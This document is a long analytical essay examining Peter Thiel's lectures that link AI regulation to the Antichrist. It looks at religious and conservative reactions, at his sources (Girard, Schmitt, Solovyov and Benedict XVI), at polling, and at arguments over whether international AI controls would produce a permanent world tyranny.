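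In the first two lectures, Thiel asked why so many public figures were suddenly talking about AI. According to Tuddenham, who drew on recordings that Politico obtained, Thiel answered that they know AI is unpopular and hope to become more popular by opposing it. He said that Barack Obama knew the Democrats had no ideas but could "at least oppose AI", and that Pope Leo needed a popular cause to distract people from the Church's child sex abuse scandals.

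The charge against Leo fits the dates badly, because Francis had already asked for a binding treaty before Leo became pope. Obama had urged Democrats to prepare a clear plan for AI, build a framework for a public conversation about it if they won the House of Representatives, and make it a central subject of the 2028 presidential campaign. Politicians in a democracy are supposed to campaign on subjects voters care about, and Obama's advice concerned American policy rather than a world authority.

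The accusation of opportunism also fits awkwardly with Thiel's theory. People can dislike AI for much smaller reasons than the end of the world, such as losing a job or living beside a data centre, and a politician can exploit those dislikes without mentioning Armageddon.

Thiel told the same audience that effective altruism had brainwashed many of the people who work on AI. He was accusing them of believing too much, whereas he had accused Obama and Leo of believing too little. Both kinds of people surely exist, but neither accusation addresses any reason that Amodei or anyone else has given for slowing down.

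Thiel's lecture of 12 October, on the "velocity" of the Antichrist, came closest to what many evangelicals already believe. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), a hostile account by an attendee, describes a trick he has performed since his PayPal days. He held out a handful of cash, asked what it was, said that it has value only because people think it does, and offered it to the audience, giving it to someone who accepted. His point was that everyone wants the freedom to give money to anyone for any reason, and that the Antichrist would end that freedom with strict worldwide controls on payments.

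The VisuNews writer recognised Thiel's warning about financial control as the familiar evangelical teaching on the mark of the beast. The overlap probably helps Thiel, since he doesn't need to persuade evangelical listeners that such control is a sign of the end, but it does little for his case about AI. The same writer reports that Thiel blamed people like Yudkowsky for having "crippled progress" and delayed technologies including AI. Thiel said this a month after Amodei asked developers to slow down because AI was advancing much faster than before.

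Thiel closed the series on 19 October with an appeal to local pride. *The Global Capital of Protestantism* (Hale, 2026) quotes a secret recording in which Thiel says people kept asking him why he had come to Nashville, a question in which he heard "a mild inferiority complex". He called the city "arguably the global capital of Protestantism" and urged his listeners not to leave finance, technology and politics to people in other cities. He said they would lose if they gave up on the battle of ideas. Hale, who sides with the pope, adds that Thiel called the Catholic Church a dubious ally.

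This appeal could weaken the alliance that Thiel needs. Protestants once considered the pope the most likely Antichrist, and the modern religious right became possible partly because evangelicals and conservative Catholics stopped treating each other as enemies. *First Things* published the best-known statement of that friendship, "Evangelicals and Catholics Together", in 1994. A campaign that sets Protestants in Nashville against Rome may win some Baptists but lose Catholics like those who read Thiel's essays in *First Things*.

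*PETER THIEL WARNS THAT A FUTURE DEMOCRATIC PRESIDENT WHO WANTS TO REGULATE* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter article, asserts that Thiel's lectures equated a hypothetical Democratic president with the Antichrist and predicted that the Vatican would not stand firm against that president. The article gives no quotation, so the claim is a rumour until someone produces the words. The only recorded remark about Democrats that Tuddenham quotes is the jibe at Obama, though Tuddenham's quotations come from the first two evenings. Thiel could have said something like this, given his earlier remarks about American presidents, or a listener could have sharpened a vaguer remark.

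According to the same article, Thiel said that the United States is the last form of the Roman empire and that no other superpower will succeed it, though the article again doesn't quote his exact words. The claim would fit the old tradition that Rome was the restrainer. It would also raise the stakes of every American election, because no other country could take over that role if America failed.

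### Protestant replies

Motycka concluded that Thiel had spent about six hours of the series on political, economic and religious history without giving the account of the Antichrist he had advertised. The VisuNews writer agreed and attributed Thiel's vagueness to an investor's habit of hedging.

In a *Baptist News Global* article published on 1 December, Smiley argues that Thiel is himself a candidate for the Antichrist, because he has extreme wealth and influence, supplies technology that helps the state watch its citizens, and believes he understands the forces that will save civilisation. *Baptist News Global* is an independent outlet that mostly serves moderate and progressive Baptists, so her article is weak evidence of opinion on the religious right.

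A very similar suspicion of Thiel comes from well within the religious right. The Washington Stand belongs to the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobbying group. One of its writers observed that Thiel's company Palantir is named after the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupt one character who uses them and drive another to despair. The writer added that a mass surveillance company sounds "more emblematic of the coming of the Antichrist". People who share Thiel's politics on many other questions are thus applying to him the traditional reading of Revelation, which casts suspicion on technology.

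Even though Thiel sells surveillance software, he could still be right that a global regulator would abuse it, and he might know better than most how. But he would lose money under many of the rules he warns against, which matters to listeners deciding whether to trust his warnings.

Janet Mefferd, a conservative Christian journalist, attacked the people who went to hear Peter Thiel speak about the Antichrist. She calls them Christian nationalists, people who want the state to favour Christianity openly. In *Christian Nationalists Caught Getting ‘Antichrist’ Theology from Transhumanist Venture Capitalist*, Mefferd (2026) writes that the audience included some of the best-known men seeking control of the Southern Baptist Convention. She asks how churchgoers would feel if they saw pictures of their pastor in a Masonic lodge, learning about the end times from a gay, libertarian billionaire with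 transhumanist views.

If Mefferd is right about who attended, Thiel has reached people with real ambitions in the country's largest Protestant denomination, though she can't tell from their attendance whether they agreed with him. They may have disliked some of what he said, because Thiel fears a union of church and state. According to USC Dornsife's summary, he thinks a centralised tyranny could hide behind "hyper-Christian" language, a warning that applies more obviously to Christian nationalists than to AI researchers.

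Other evangelicals worry about the theology. Costello, in *Peter Thiel and Antichrist*, warns that faulty ideas about the end times from charismatic leaders "have never gone well for the Church", though he and his guest found some good in the lectures. A summary at Patheos describes views that might alarm him. It says Thiel expects society to collapse and give way to a more Christlike age that would amount to the return of Christ, whereas most evangelicals expect Christ to come back in person. It also says he sees Trump, or perhaps Vance, as the restrainer, which is more definite than anything in the longer transcripts.

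The Christian Post, an evangelical news site, simply reported the leaked lectures, including a prediction that the Antichrist would exploit fear of war to offer "peace at any price". Its readers would have found that prediction familiar even without the connection to AI.

### Conservatives who want AI restrained

Some religious and populist conservatives hold roughly the opposite view to Thiel's on AI. They came to it largely on their own.

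In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution on AI in which they asked leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use it with great care and to keep human dignity at the centre of any rules. They started from the belief that God made people in his image, as the Vatican does. Four years earlier, the denomination's public policy arm had published a statement of principles signed by dozens of evangelical leaders, who rejected any use of AI by governments or companies to violate human rights and said that people should never hand the authority to govern to a machine. So these Baptists fear tyranny and think AI is one way it could come.

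In May 2025 two evangelical pastors with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote him an open letter about the race to build more powerful AI. They wanted the United States to lead in tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, and did not want machines smarter than people that nobody knew how to control. Yudkowsky makes almost the same distinction, but the pastors appealed to an American president and proposed nothing like his treaty.

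Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, an evangelical Republican, took a harder tone in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. He described the AI industry's plans as a transhumanist project that threatened the liberty and worth of working people. He wants US officials to regulate American companies under US law.

Steve Bannon, a Catholic who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017, regularly opposes AI on his programme *War Room*. Joe Allen, who covers the subject for him, published *Dark Aeon* in 2023, a book about what he sees as a transhumanist war on humanity. In October 2025 Bannon signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, the friar who wrote the essay on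 Thiel's heresy, also signed.

The Baptist resolution, the pastors' letter and Hawley's speech came before the San Francisco lectures made Thiel's theory famous, and the superintelligence statement doesn't mention the theory. All four are therefore better read as a rival view than as replies to Thiel.

These people matter to the argument because several of them share Thiel's fear of global control. Bannon has spent years attacking "globalists", and Hawley is a nationalist. They fear both the companies building AI and any authority above the American government, and see no need to choose between the two fears. In the second and third steps of Thiel's argument, fear of catastrophe leads to a demand for universal power. Bannon fears AI but does not demand universal power.

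Thiel could answer that no real catastrophe has yet tested these convictions, and that frightened people may accept what they now reject. An American ban would also not bind China. Nationalists could try to keep other countries from getting advanced chips or accept a treaty with mutual inspections, but some of Bannon's listeners would probably see such a treaty as the first step towards the world government they oppose.

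### What polls can tell

Most of this evidence comes from leaders and commentators, who may not speak for ordinary believers. Surveys give some idea of the relevant views those believers already hold.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults in April 2022 and asked whether humanity was living in the end times. Thirty-nine per cent said yes, as did 63% of evangelical Protestants. So millions of Americans already think about current events in terms that Thiel can use. But we can't tell from their answers what they regard as the sign, and a person who expects the end soon might be as suspicious of AI as of its regulator.

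Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent of them, and 79% of the Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. White evangelicals are among the most loyal Republican voters, so it would be surprising if most of them opposed such rules, but the Republican figure is only a rough guide to their views. The question was also about rules made by the American government, which Thiel's followers could support while opposing a treaty.

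Neither survey tested Thiel's claim. Nor did Lifeway, which asked pastors in 2016 what the Antichrist is but not how he would come to power. A proper test would require asking the same religious Americans whether they expect a future Antichrist and whether they would support an international agreement to limit AI. If those who expect him opposed the agreement much more often than otherwise similar believers who do not, Thiel would at least be describing a fear that people have. Asking them about a national law as well would separate distrust of foreign control from distrust of regulation in general.

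## Do scripture and Thiel's other sources support his reading?

Thiel takes his picture of the Antichrist from an unusual group of writers. He took an account of violence from the French theorist René Girard, the fear of a unified world from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, and the charming humanitarian ruler from a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. He also claims Pope Benedict XVI as a fellow believer in the last days. Each of the four supports him on some point, but none wrote that people who want to restrain technology would bring the Antichrist to power. Thiel bases that idea, which matters most to the argument about AI, largely on his own reasoning and on two comic books.

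### Girard on rivalry and scapegoats

Girard believed that people learn what to want by copying others. Two people who copy each other come to want the same thing, and each one's interest makes it more attractive to the other. As more people join in, the rivalry threatens to destroy the group, until everyone's anger settles on one victim. They kill him or drive him out, and peace returns, which convinces them that he was guilty. Girard called this the scapegoat mechanism and thought that all early religions and states grew out of it.

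In Girard's view, the crucifixion weakened the scapegoat mechanism because the Gospel writers tell the story from the victim's side and declare him innocent. People who have absorbed that story find it harder to unite against a scapegoat. This is a moral advance, but a frightening one, because nothing equally effective has replaced scapegoating as a way to stop a fight, and modern weapons have removed the limits on how far a fight can go. Thiel applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Straussian Moment*, an essay he presented at Stanford in 2004 and published in 2007. He wrote that a few states might just manage to keep a cold war stable, but that others would want the bomb for its prestige.

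Girard also wrote about the Antichrist in *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning* (1999), where he described a movement that outdoes Christians in its concern for victims and boasts of bringing the peace and tolerance they failed to deliver. Thiel's kindly humanitarian Antichrist clearly derives from this account. But Girard's Antichrist wants to abolish moral prohibitions, not impose a new one on scientists as Thiel's does.

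Thiel and Girard also differ on what to do. Asked for practical advice after his 2023 Paris lecture, Thiel said that he, like Girard, didn't really offer any. According to the *WIRED* article that Reader Supported News reposted, Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian in the audience, told him he was wrong about Girard, who used to tell young people to go to church. Thiel has since repeated that advice in public. Girard meant it to include imitating Christ and refusing to retaliate, not just attending church.

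Paul Leslie, who belonged to the same Stanford reading group as Thiel in the 1990s, thinks Thiel has a much darker view of human nature than Girard did. In *From Philosophy to Power*, Leslie traces this partly to Robert Hamerton-Kelly, the campus minister who organised the group and treated violence as an automatic part of human nature. Girard called imitation "intrinsically good" because it opens people to one another, and he thought violence was very common but not inevitable. If Girard was right, nations could in principle learn peaceful habits from each other, and peace between them would not have to be a fraud.

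Girard's theory applies to the AI race at least as well as to the people who want to stop it. When two powers each build AI mainly because the other is building it, they are doing what he feared. His readers could reasonably conclude that both should hold back. Girard would probably have expected little from a treaty, since he thought politics could not control this kind of escalation, but that doesn't justify racing.

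### Schmitt and the power that restrains

Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, held that politics consists of telling friends from enemies. In a single world state nobody would have an enemy, and he associated that kind of unity with the Antichrist. He thought Paul's katechon had held it back, and he took the katechon to be the Christian empire, "the historical power to restrain the appearance of the Antichrist". Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* describes the succession he saw, from Rome through the medieval German emperors to the Third Reich. After the war, he put his hopes in a world divided into several large blocs.

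Of Thiel's sources, Schmitt is the closest to him politically, because both men see a united world as the great danger and division as protection against it. Paul gives them less support than they need, because he mentions a restrainer but never asks his readers to build one, join one or keep one in power.

Thiel learned much of this from Palaver, a lifelong peace activist who had studied Schmitt in order to refute him. In a paper he presented at Stanford in 1996, Palaver said Schmitt's "greatest failure" was his faith in Hitler as a katechon. Horror at the Nazis' crimes had led governments to found the United Nations, so Schmitt's restrainer had helped to produce the kind of global institution it was supposed to prevent. Thiel, then 28, introduced himself after the talk. According to the *WIRED* article, Thiel's recent lectures and interviews often echo Palaver's papers and sometimes closely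 paraphrase them, though he has never publicly acknowledged Palaver. The two still argue in private. Palaver hosted the Innsbruck lectures in August 2025 and said he hoped to get Thiel to reconsider. About twenty theologians were invited, according to the Austrian magazine *Falter*, as quoted by The Nerd Reich.

Thiel did heed the warning against identifying the katechon, or restrainer, too closely with any earthly power. He often says that a katechon can turn into the Antichrist, he refused to say whether Trump is a katechon, and he has handed out T-shirts with the warning "Don't Immanentize the Katechon". He told UnHerd that Schmitt had struggled to identify a katechon after 1948. Critics who call Thiel a simple follower of Schmitt overlook this caution.

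Palaver (2025) thinks the caution does not go far enough. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, he argues that the katechon belongs to the old world of scapegoating because it uses violence to hold violence back. He points to Russia, where a council chaired by Patriarch Kirill declared the war on Ukraine holy in March 2024 and described Russia as a katechon against a satanic West. Any empire can claim to be the katechon, and Paul left no way to check the claim.

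Palaver also finds a conflict between Thiel's two favourite passages. In the first letter to the Thessalonians, Paul warns against people who promise peace and security, which Palaver says is exactly what a katechon, or restrainer, promises. He concludes that Paul did not write the second letter, where the katechon appears. Readers who think Paul wrote both can answer that a power may hold off chaos for a while without promising lasting safety. Even so, the warning applies to people who trust in an American empire as much as to people who trust in a world government.

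### An early version, after 11 September

*The Straussian Moment* presents Thiel's theory before he applied it to AI. He began with the attacks of 2001 and asked what could deter a few suicidal fanatics now that technology let "a tiny number of people" do enormous damage. He wrote that the West's new sense of weakness required more security and less freedom. Bostrom started from a similar worry fifteen years later.

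The Antichrist appears in the part about Schmitt. He takes over the world by promising "peace and security", and he does it through comfort, without anyone needing to fear that the world will end. People stop quarrelling about God and justice, amuse themselves with video games and soap operas, and forget that they have souls.

Thiel also reported Schmitt's view that a world state could never unite humanity unless aliens invaded, because people unite only against an enemy. In the later lectures, runaway AI and the other catastrophes replace the aliens by giving all of humanity something to fear together, which Schmitt had thought impossible. This ingenious fix to Schmitt's theory is Thiel's own, so he cannot cite Schmitt as support for it.

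In 2004, a year after starting Palantir, Thiel himself recommended Echelon, which he described as the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services, over the United Nations. He called Echelon "the decisive path to a truly global pax Americana".

Thiel spends most of the essay working through other people's ideas, so how much of this he was endorsing is open to argument. The European Conservative reads it as an attempt to show that Girard understood the modern world better than his rivals did. Leslie thinks Schmitt's influence is too strong for Thiel's disclaimers to undo, and notes that Thiel never examines himself in 12,000 words. The ending favours the European Conservative's reading, because Thiel rules out a return to Schmitt's politics and advises a Christian leader to side with peace "in every close case". That is good advice, but it fits poorly with his later habit of treating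 promises of peace as a mark of the enemy.

### Solovyov's emperor

In Solovyov's story, published in 1900, the Antichrist is a brilliant man of thirty-three, a philanthropist and vegetarian who believes in God but loves only himself. He writes a best-seller called *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, in which every reader finds his own opinions confirmed. The leaders of a united Europe make him their president, and he soon becomes emperor of the world and ends war and hunger.

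The emperor has only the churches left to win over, so he calls them to a council in Jerusalem and offers each what it seems to love most. The Catholics may have the pope back in Rome with his old authority, the Orthodox get a museum of Christian antiquities, and the Protestants get an institute for free research on the Bible. Most of the delegates side with him. He asks the rest what they value most in Christianity. Elder John, who leads the remaining Orthodox, answers that it is Christ himself, and invites the emperor to confess that Jesus Christ came in the flesh, rose from the dead and will come again. When the emperor cannot, John cries out that the emperor is the Antichrist and is struck dead by lightning.

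Thiel has good reason to like Solovyov's story, in which people love a world ruler for his generosity. He told the Hoover Institution audience that he prefers it to Benson's novel and that its united Europe still resonates. In his Rome lectures, he used the ruler's best-selling book to explain what he calls a political miracle, a promise to reconcile everyone's wishes without anyone giving anything up. Voters might usefully remember that book when a politician promises perfectly safe AI without anyone making sacrifices.

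However, Elder John's question does not help Thiel identify suspects, because it has nothing to do with policy. It comes from the letters of John, where an antichrist is someone who denies Christ. The emperor provides real peace and bread, and John objects only to his offering them in place of Christ. Knowing that an official wants to inspect data centres, or that an investor wants to build them, would therefore not show whether either of them passes John's test.

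Solovyov's emperor does not oppose technology either. His court magician has mastered the latest Western science along with Eastern mysticism, and impresses crowds by drawing electricity from the sky. Thiel can fairly say that he is updating the story, since Solovyov wrote before anyone had reason to fear science as people do now. But in that case, the part about AI comes from Thiel's update and not from Solovyov.

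### Benedict and the professor from Tübingen

Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe make their claim about Benedict in First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which came out in July 2026. They say he believed he was living in the end times but hinted at it for decades and spoke clearly only after he had resigned. Their evidence includes these statements:

- In a New York lecture of 1988, while still Cardinal Ratzinger, he noted that Solovyov's Antichrist had a theology doctorate from Tübingen, where he himself had taught.
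- In 2007, as pope, he invited Cardinal Giacomo Biffi to speak to the Vatican's leaders about Solovyov's story, and praised the talk as a "precise diagnosis of our situation today".
- In a private letter of 2015 he wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding".
- In an interview of 2018 he spoke of an "anti-Christian creed" in modern society and called it natural to fear the Antichrist's spiritual power.

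These show that Benedict took the Antichrist seriously, which many educated Catholics would have found embarrassing. They do not establish that he thought the end was near, because a Christian can see the Antichrist's power at work in any century, as 1 John does in the first. Benedict's 2018 examples also count against Thiel's reading. They were the pressure to accept same-sex marriage, abortion and the production of human beings in laboratories, and the last of these is a technology he wanted to stop. Thiel could reply that in the same interview Benedict warned of a worldwide dictatorship of ideologies that only seem humane. That sounds like Thiel's Antichrist, though it concerns morals and not the control of dangerous machines.

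Thiel and Wolfe also leave out Benedict's most relevant writing on their subject, his 2009 encyclical, which called for a world political authority with the power to enforce its decisions. They read Benedict as an esoteric writer, much as the philosopher Leo Strauss read Plato, so they could argue that his public documents concealed his private fears. But if readers can discount whatever an author says openly, they can attribute almost any view to him.

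In their most daring suggestion, Thiel and Wolfe say Benedict may have suspected a particular person of being the Antichrist. They reject Pope Francis and propose Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian at Tübingen who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic as a basis for peace. Their evidence is the Tübingen joke, a hostile essay about Küng by a friend of Benedict's, and Benedict's recommendation of that essay in a debate. They don't mention that Benedict invited Küng to a long and friendly meeting in September 2005, a few months after becoming pope, or that the Vatican spoke well of Küng's work on the common ethic in a statement afterwards. Catholic Outlook accuses Thiel of calling theologians who believe in dialogue between religions "antichrist". That overstates it a little, because he and Wolfe attribute the suspicion to Benedict and say that the idea of an Antichrist at a university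 now feels "antiquated and silly".

Specialists disagree about Thiel's reading of Pope Benedict XVI (Joseph Ratzinger). Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says that Thiel misunderstands Ratzinger and uses him to support a Catholicism allied with the Trump administration. One of Thiel's own quotations supports this objection, because in it Ratzinger predicted in 1969 a small, spiritual Church "not presuming upon a political mandate". VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times*, by contrast, accepts Thiel's main claim about Benedict and adds evidence for it, such as Benedict's decision to make the medieval visionary Hildegard of Bingen a Doctor of the Church.

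The same article also reports a serious problem for Thiel, which is that in 1516 the Fifth Lateran Council forbade preachers to announce a fixed time for the Antichrist's coming and called those who had done so liars. The council was following Augustine, who had told a fellow bishop that nobody could know the date even approximately. The Roman Catechism of 1566 gives Thiel some support, since it says that Jesus described the signs so that people would recognise them. Thiel tries to keep within the rules by saying that he wants to know the century, not the day or the hour, which might comply with the council's ban but still conflicts with Augustine's view.

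The essay has less to do with AI than its reputation suggests. Thiel and Wolfe never mention regulation in it, and they mention AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. Fortune puts regulation at the centre of the essay and remarks that its Antichrist resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel. That remark fits the San Francisco lectures better than it fits the essay.

### Two comic books

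Thiel and Wolfe link fear to world government in the earlier essay, *Voyages to the End of the World* (First Things, 2025), which cites neither Solovyov nor Benedict. They ask whether science will summon or suppress the Antichrist, and look for answers in four works of fiction.

| Work | Antichrist figure, as Thiel and Wolfe read it | His relation to science |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Bacon, *New Atlantis* (1626) | Joabin, who secretly governs an island of inventors | Rules through it |
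| Jonathan Swift, *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) | The king of a flying island | Uses it to punish his subjects |
| Alan Moore, *Watchmen* (1986–87) | Adrian Veidt, a billionaire | Uses it to frighten the world into uniting |
| Eiichiro Oda, *One Piece* (since 1997) | Imu, the hidden head of a World Government | Suppresses it |

In *Watchmen*, a superhero comic set during the Cold War, Veidt builds a monster, passes it off as an alien invader and kills millions in New York. The terrified superpowers make peace under a world government. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future", which is Thiel's main argument against AI safety campaigners. The ruler who holds back science comes from *One Piece*, a Japanese pirate series in which a scientist reveals that the World Government has hidden the advanced technology of an earlier age.

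A novel or a comic like *Watchmen* can show that a course of events is imaginable, but not that it is likely. The comparison is weakest for AI, because Veidt's alien is a hoax, while Thiel concedes that the dangers of AI are partly real. A campaigner who reports a real danger is acting quite differently from Veidt, even if both want rival powers to cooperate.

The essay ends by saying that a Christian asked to choose between Antichrist and Armageddon should answer "Neither" and pray for new miracles and new technologies. Farrow objects that the biblical answer can only be "both", because the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his end there. Thiel could defend his hope by replying that prophecy is a warning people may still heed, which would make the biblical sequence avoidable. But he needs the sequence to be fixed when he argues against regulators, because his claim that giving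 up freedom would not bring safety depends on Armageddon following the Antichrist anyway.

Farrow's deeper complaint is that Thiel and Wolfe show almost no interest in Jesus. He says that in their scheme entrepreneurs become the katechon by keeping technology moving too fast for any world power to capture. He replies that inventions cannot summon or restrain the Antichrist unless Christ and Antichrist are themselves products of technology. He thinks the lust for power is what needs restraining, and he sees no sign that technology investors have less of it than other people.

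He also doubts their claim that Bacon was a secret atheist who sympathised with the Antichrist, though he agrees that *New Atlantis* contains coded warnings about the island. He is puzzled by their treatment of Joabin, whom Bacon describes as Jewish and circumcised. Thiel and Wolfe add that Joabin is gay and count both traits as signs from the book of Daniel. They offer this as an interpretation of Bacon, not as a claim about Jews, and Thiel's case against AI treaties does not depend on it. Still, they repeat the old legend of a Jewish Antichrist without warning readers about the harm it has done.

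### "Peace and safety" as a clue

Much of Thiel's argument comes from outside the Bible, so it depends heavily on the one biblical phrase he quotes constantly, "peace and safety." In the interview *Pourquoi l'Église de Léon XIV dit non* (Gressani, 2026), Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit who works in the Vatican's department for culture and education, explains that the Greek word for safety, *asphaleia*, suggests firm ground on which nobody stumbles. He says Paul was warning people who felt so secure that they no longer thought they needed saving. Paul did not object to peace, and he ended by telling the congregation to encourage and strengthen one another.

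Thiel, by contrast, applies the phrase to disarmament agreements, climate treaties and plans to regulate AI. Spadaro compares this to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife, because anyone who argues for peace or caution sounds like the Antichrist, and so every objection confirms the theory. He thinks Thiel had decided that regulation was bad before he turned to the Bible. Spadaro also notes that Palantir does better business in a divided world at war than in a well-regulated one, but he allows that Thiel may be sincere.

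The phrase is common. The first purpose listed in the United Nations Charter is to maintain "international peace and security", and nearly every government promises its citizens something similar. Suppose the Antichrist would be certain to use the slogan and nine out of ten ordinary leaders use it too. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a given leader was the Antichrist should then raise that to about 1.1% on hearing the leader use it. Thiel himself called for more security after 2001 and chairs a company that sells it, which also suggests that using such words is weak evidence of being the Antichrist.

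Thiel's best reply is that the slogan, like a warning of catastrophe, counts as a sign only when it comes with a demand for power over the whole world. Many New Testament scholars think Paul was echoing Roman propaganda, in which the emperors took credit for peace and security, so Thiel has reason to read the verse politically. And if there are many antichrists before the last one, as 1 John suggests, a Christian should expect the sign to fit many people.

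This answers the charge that the clue is useless, but only by turning the phrase into a general warning against trusting any power that offers complete safety. That warning would apply first to the Roman empire, which most early interpreters took to be the restrainer. An American government that promised to keep the world safe by winning the AI race would deserve the same suspicion as a treaty organisation.

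Spadaro is a little unfair when he says that, for Thiel, the mere word "peace" is enough to convict someone. By his own account, Thiel told the audience in Rome that there was perhaps a 20% chance of a truly just peace and a 60% chance of an unjust one, with the chance of a third world war well below 20%. Thiel therefore believes that a just peace is possible. Spadaro also grants that unjust peace is a real danger, and cites the Yalta agreement of 1945, which stabilized Europe by leaving half the continent under Soviet control. But Thiel has not supplied a way to tell a just peace from an unjust one in advance, which negotiators of an AI agreement would badly need.

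### Legionnaires and scapegoats

Girard's readers also object that Thiel, as a follower of Girard, should be the last person to call anyone a legionnaire of the Antichrist. Spadaro says that Girard wanted people to expose scapegoating and get beyond it, while Thiel treats it almost as a tactic to handle intelligently.

Some features of the accusation fit Girard's pattern. A crowd looking for a scapegoat blames a few people for troubles they could not have caused. Thiel dates the slowdown in science to about the 1970s, and a listener in Nashville heard him blame people like Yudkowsky for crippling progress. But Bostrom was born in 1973, Yudkowsky in 1979 and Thunberg in 2003, so none of them had a part in cancelling the supersonic airliners or the missions to the Moon. They also have far less money and political influence than Thiel.

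The label "legionnaire" is also easily extended to more people. In San Francisco, Thiel applied it to three named people and gave his reason. RealClearReligion's *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Obsession* (2025), summarising a report in *The Washington Post*, describes the legionnaires as critics of technology, AI and financial innovation in general, which would include the Southern Baptists who passed the resolution on AI.

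Thiel has a reasonable defence. A scapegoat, in Girard's sense, is someone a mob punishes for things he did not do, and Thiel has not called for anyone to be punished. He is attacking public figures for opinions they have published, and Bostrom did describe a worldwide surveillance system. If Girard's theory treated all criticism of influential thinkers as persecution, it would rule out ordinary debate. Thiel also calls these figures legionnaires, not the Antichrist, and in *The Pope and the Antichrist* he and Wolfe describe naming a suspect as a "down-market temptation".

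That defence works against the charge of scapegoating in the full sense, but less well for Thiel's choice of words. He could have said that Bostrom underrates the danger of tyranny, and Bostrom could have answered him. Nobody can answer a charge of serving the enemy of God without seeming to confirm it, and nobody feels obliged to compromise with a person accused of that. Girard saw how people who know that scapegoating is wrong still do it. Leslie recalls him saying at a 1993 meeting of the reading group that "the only way you can be violent is against the violent ones". People who believe they are defending the world against a future tyrant can excuse much harshness towards those they think are helping him.

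The same applies to Thiel's opponents, several of whom have called him the Antichrist in return. Palaver, who has argued with Thiel longer than any of them, worried that the *WIRED* reporter might be scapegoating him. He told her that anyone who understands Girard has to ask whom they are scapegoating themselves.

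## Would international control of AI become a permanent world state?

Thiel's warning includes a prediction that can be judged separately from his reading of Paul. He expects that if countries set up a body strong enough to stop dangerous AI, it will grow into a world government, become a tyranny and never fall. People were arguing about this long before AI became a political subject. Since 1945, governments have also set up several international bodies to control dangerous technologies, so there is some evidence of how such bodies behave.

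### Why a world tyranny might last

The best argument that such a tyranny would be permanent comes from the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on "the totalitarian threat" in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), a book co-edited by one of Thiel's "legionnaires". Caplan argues that popular revolt played almost no part in ending the worst regimes of the 20th century. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because foreign armies defeated him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and communist rule was very secure even while they were starving millions of people. Their systems softened later, under successors who no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth.

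Caplan thinks these successors lost faith largely because senior officials travelled and saw that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it would stagnate, and its neighbours would eventually be strong enough to remove it. A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible.

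Thiel's remark that a world state would leave "no outside left" is mostly about ordinary people having nowhere to flee. The law professor Ilya Somin made the same point for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Caplan's point about officials is a reason to think the regime would also fail to reform from within.

Caplan made nearly all of Thiel's political argument fifteen years earlier, without invoking the Antichrist. He wrote that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for world government, and that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether unification is the greater threat.

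Unlike Thiel, Caplan gave numerical estimates. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate rose to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and dropped to 0.1% if the number did not fall. Somin, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, put the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at "far less than 50%" even if a world government already existed, but thought that a small chance of something so terrible should still worry people.

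Caplan says these are guesses, but the gap between 25% and 0.1% shows that he sees nearly all the danger in countries merging. A treaty among countries that remain independent does not merge them, so Thiel needs the further claim that the treaty would lead to a merger.

Caplan's argument has other limits. He admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is a single observation. He also thinks a few totalitarian states could keep one another stable, as in Orwell's *1984*, so a divided world is safe only if some of the rivals are free. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a world government would probably start out democratic, and the danger was that it might not stay that way. He concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism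 is "the lesser evil".

People who study existential risk have addressed these concerns. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, refers readers to Caplan's chapter. Thiel is right, though, that some people in the field want a world government. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) told fellow researchers that he had favoured one since 1978. He also complained of a "strong libertarian bias in this community", so he evidently did not think most of his audience agreed.

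A strict AI treaty might also need extensive surveillance, and even more if engineers learned to train dangerous systems on fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and that the number halves every year. After ten years it would take about 100, and inspectors would have to search offices and garages as well as warehouses.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make a tyranny last longer, because the old regimes kept people in fear without it. The main danger to those regimes came from party members who were secretly sceptical. So surveillance could make a world state more oppressive, but on his account it would be permanent because it had no free rivals.

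### The campaign for one world

World government means all of humankind under one political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) notes that it has arguably never existed. It has seldom had as much support as it did just after Hiroshima, when the conditions Thiel describes were all present. A new weapon had destroyed two cities, a world war had just ended, and famous scientists were warning that another world war could kill most people on Earth.

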